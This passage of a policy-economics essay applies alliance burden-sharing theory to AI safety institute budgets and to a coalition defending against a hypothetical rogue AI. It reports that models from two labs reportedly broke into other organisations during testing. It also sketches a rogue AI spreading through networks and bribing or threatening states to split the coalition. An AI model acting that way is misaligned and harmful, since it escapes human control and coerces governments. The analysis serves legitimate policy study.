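So far, Britain provides a little over half of the three AI institutes' combined budget at recent exchange rates, and Japan provides most of the rest. But the Olson–Zeckhauser theory would predict that the United States contributes the most, since it has by far the largest economy.

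One possible reason is that testing and research are close to best-shot goods, for which a smaller state that moves first can end up paying for everyone. Britain opened its institute in November 2023 with an initial £100 million. The United States opened its own three months later, and the two have tested models together, so Washington gets some of the benefit of British spending. The American government may also be counting on its own companies to do the work, or may simply see less danger. It is impossible to tell from budgets which of these explanations applies, and a better test would be whether Washington spent more after a British cut.

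If many countries' budgets grew steadily without any frightening event, that would count against the prediction. Japan is a partial example. In December 2025 its prime minister, Takaichi Sanae, ordered a drastic strengthening of the institute, citing growing unease about AI safety but no particular disaster.

### Once states feel exposed

NATO's frontline allies raised their spending fastest after Russia invaded Ukraine. If a joint defence against a rogue AI follows that pattern, the states that feel most exposed will contribute the most for their size, whether they are large or small.

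In the joint product model, fear raises a very small state's spending only if some of the value of defence is private. Suppose fear raises the weight such a state puts on defence from 0.001 to 0.01. By the earlier formula, if half of the value is private, its spending rises from 0.05% of income to 0.5%. If none of the value is private, the state spends nothing, however frightened it is.

A frightened small state can therefore be expected to spend heavily on its own networks, backup power and analysts, while still leaving most of the research to others. Estonia responded to the threat from Russia in a similar way, paying for its own forces and leaving the nuclear deterrent to larger allies. The prediction would be wrong if, after a serious incident, small states put most of their new money into research that everybody could use.

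Two incidents in July 2026 offer a weak first test. OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked another company, and days later Anthropic said its models had broken into three other organisations during testing. McNeil's report doesn't describe the systems resisting shutdown, so they fall short of a rogue AI, but the incidents made the idea less abstract.

The EU added 38 people to its AI Office on the day of Anthropic's announcement, but it had presumably planned the posts already, since a scheduled date for enforcing the AI Act was two days away. The American request for $28.0 million and Japan's increase both came before the incidents.

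Britain's extra £120 million, announced in October, is the best candidate for a real response to the two incidents. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports it alongside the concern they had raised. But Britain was already the biggest spender of the three. Nothing suggests that it was more exposed than Japan or Germany, and one government's increase can't show that exposure makes states contribute more.

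### Fair shares and national benefits

US presidents' complaints about stingy allies did little to raise NATO budgets, and there is no obvious reason why appeals to fairness would work better for AI. It is also unclear who would make them. The United States complained most in NATO, where it carried a heavy burden, but in the AI table its contribution is the lowest as a share of GDP.

A government may respond better to a comparison it has chosen itself. Takaichi told ministers to aim for an institute of 200 people, on a par with Britain's. Japan treated the British team as a standard to reach, much as some allies seem to have treated the 2% target, whereas a pure free-rider would have taken it as a reason to hire fewer people. Japan's Cabinet Office says the country needs more staff and money to lead in writing international rules, a motive that has little to do with fairness.

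The prediction with the best support so far is that states will give more when the spending also brings them benefits of their own. The Japanese, British and American governments all justify their AI safety spending partly in this way. The Japanese plan says the institute's purpose is to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. HM Treasury promises that its wider package, which includes the £120 million, will reduce dependence on other countries and support British firms. NIST says the extra American money would pay for testing for cyber, chemical and biological threats, and would also promote the adoption of American AI abroad and "marketplace dominance over foreign competitors".

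This should make small states more generous than the pure public-good model predicts, as it seems to have done with NATO's infrastructure. It also makes the budgets a worse measure of protection. A dollar spent helping an American company win customers in Asia does nothing to stop a rogue AI, but it counts as much as a dollar spent testing whether a model will disobey.

### Two rivals and a few companies

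NATO had one dominant member and its main enemy was outside the alliance, whereas the two strongest states in AI are each other's main rivals. McNeil places the EU a distant third. The White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* says the United States is "in a race" and intends to win it. The American institute wants more money partly to analyse advanced Chinese models, so its work treats China more as a subject of study than as a partner.

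Rivalry can make the large country unwilling to pay, and the theory depends on its paying. In the earlier game, the larger country pays the whole cost of 4 because the defence is worth 5 to it and only 3 to its neighbour. Suppose that each country also counts half of the other's net gain as a loss to itself. If the larger country pays the whole cost, its neighbour gains 3 for free, so the larger country ends up with 5 − 4 − 1.5 = −0.5. It would rather do nothing, and the region goes undefended.

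The two countries could still strike a bargain. If the larger pays 3 and the smaller pays 1, each has a net gain of 2. The other's gain cancels half of that, which leaves both better off by 1. Rivals might agree, then, to share a cost that neither would bear alone. But each would need a way to check that the other was paying, and the incident channel, as announced, doesn't provide one.

Companies complicate matters further because they own the most capable systems. Britain's institute has privileged access to leading models, according to Japan's Cabinet Office, and Japan's institute signed a cooperation agreement with Anthropic in October 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised a new British laboratory for biological threats up to £200 million in credits to use their models. At face value, that is more than three years of the British institute's regular budget, though supplying the credits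 probably costs the companies much less. NATO has no real equivalent, because its member governments own most of the alliance's missiles, whereas AI companies can choose which governments get access to their models.

Other states also have to trust what the leading state tells them. *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by PBS News in November, says the White House had asked officials at the American institute, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to report informally to a White House office. According to the report, this raised concerns about the institute's independence. If foreign governments suspect political influence over its findings, they will have more reason to pay for their own testers. This would fit Olson and Zeckhauser's paradox that allies contribute more when they don't rely on one another,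 though some of the extra money would go on repeating the same tests.

### No front line and little time

Geography explains much about NATO's recent budgets. But a rogue AI that spreads through computer networks borders no country, so Portugal might be as exposed to it as Estonia.

This could change the prediction about size. Among the allies that don't border Russia, larger economies tended to carry heavier burdens in 2025. If an AI danger threatened all states about equally, we might expect the same pattern, as Olson and Zeckhauser's theory predicts. The institutes' budgets don't show it yet, but that's unsurprising while most governments feel little danger.

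Some states might still see themselves as the front line. A country with many data centres could expect a rogue AI to hide there, and one that runs nearly all its public services online has more to lose from an attack. The first country to suffer serious damage would probably feel exposed in any case. Predicting which states will feel exposed is harder than it was for NATO, because Lithuania's location made its exposure clear in 2014, whereas nobody knows which of these kinds of exposure would matter.

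Time is a more serious difference. The European allies and Canada did most of their rearming from 2024 onwards, two years after Russia invaded Ukraine, and Ukraine's resistance gave them that time. The crisis in the RAND exercise unfolded in about a week.

If a rogue AI started on 100 machines and doubled that number every week, it would be on about 100,000 after ten weeks. A government that reacted as fast as NATO's members did would still be preparing its next budget. Nobody knows how quickly a real system would spread, and it might stall for lack of suitable computers. But at anything like this rate, states would have to fight with whatever they had paid for beforehand.

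If the AI moves fast, the prediction about how much states contribute before an alarm matters more than the one about how much they contribute after it. NATO members could free-ride for years and then rearm, but a coalition against a fast-moving AI might never have time to catch up. High effort after the alarm would be of little use except in tasks that take only days, such as disconnecting networks.

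### An adversary that makes offers

A capable rogue AI might study the coalition against it and try to break it up, most simply by rewarding states that stayed out. The enemy in Olson and Zeckhauser's model doesn't react, so the model doesn't cover this.

Suppose a small state would lose 10 by shutting down the infected machines on its territory, and gain 12 from the added safety and its neighbours' goodwill. Joining leaves it better off by 2, so the AI can keep it out with an offer worth 3, perhaps stolen money or a promise to leave its power stations alone. If the shutdown works only when all thirty states act, the AI can defeat it by winning over the one state that would accept the smallest offer.

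A mild version of this problem arose during the Cold War, when American officials eased their demands on West Germany partly because they feared it would come to terms with the Soviet Union. Because West Germany could plausibly defect, it had bargaining power that Luxembourg lacked. In a coalition that needs every member, even a state as small as Luxembourg would have that power if it had enough data centres.

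A state would have no way to make the AI keep its word after the coalition had failed, so a government that thought this through should refuse the AI's offer. It might accept anyway if the AI paid in advance, or if it believed that the coalition was going to lose. The coalition could outbid the AI, which in the example would mean adding a little over 1 to what the state gains by joining. But other members might then hint that they had offers too.

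A rogue AI might weaken a joint defence more by threatening states than by bribing them. If it attacked whichever states led the effort against it, each government would prefer that another went first. Small allies pay for their own armies because they get private benefits from them, but a state that led this effort would bring harm on itself.

### Would fear make states pay?

Olson and Zeckhauser give some grounds for optimism, since they thought extreme danger could make defence nearly a superior good and so even out the allies' burdens. A rogue AI that threatened every country's survival would seem to be a better example of such danger than Russia, since Spain can feel safe from Russia.

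The two-country formula shows how afraid the countries must be for this to happen. The table again uses incomes of 100 and 80, but with a higher weight on defence for both countries.

| Weight on defence | Larger country's burden | Smaller country's burden | Total, as a share of the best total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 4% | 0% | 56% |
| 0.4 | 32.5% | 15.6% | 62.5% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 25% | 67% |
| 0.9 | 83.6% | 79.5% | 91% |

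The burdens become more equal as fear grows, but they are nearly equal only when both countries are ready to give up almost everything else. At a weight of 0.5, which means an enormous war effort, the smaller country still carries a much lighter burden. Defence never quite becomes a superior good under this formula, so the table may overstate the inequality when people are fighting for their lives.

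Hirshleifer's weakest-link argument is more encouraging because it holds even without such extreme fear. On this argument, governments contribute as long as each knows its own effort is indispensable and trusts the rest to do their part.

The more familiar of two reasons for pessimism is that governments may not believe in the danger. ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reports that Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said that the technology must develop under human control. If the country with the most resources thinks the threat is imaginary, it won't contribute a large share of the defence, and smaller states can cite its view as a reason to wait.

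Even a government that believes in the danger may think its own effort would be futile. Olson and Zeckhauser used this sense of futility to explain why pacifism appeals to people in small countries. Many of the RAND players, who were playing the American government, had similar doubts, and the government of a smaller country such as Denmark is unlikely to be more confident.

How much a government is willing to contribute depends on how likely it thinks a disaster is, multiplied by how much of that risk it thinks its own effort would remove. If a government sees a 10% chance of a disaster that would cost it half of a year's national income, and its own effort would cut that chance to 9.99%, the effort is worth 0.005% of GDP to it. That is about two and a half times Britain's present share, even though this government takes the danger very seriously. If everything depends on its contribution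 and the other states have already made theirs, the same government should be willing to pay up to 5%, a thousand times as much. If it sees only a 1% chance of disaster, both figures fall by nine-tenths or more, because it can't expect its effort to remove more risk than it believes exists.

A government's contribution could therefore depend more on how much it thinks the defence needs its help than on how frightened it is. In NATO, a small ally could see that thirty other members might defend the alliance without it. A state with a large cluster of unguarded chips could not assume that others would manage without its help, if someone had warned it in time that a rogue AI was looking for such a cluster.
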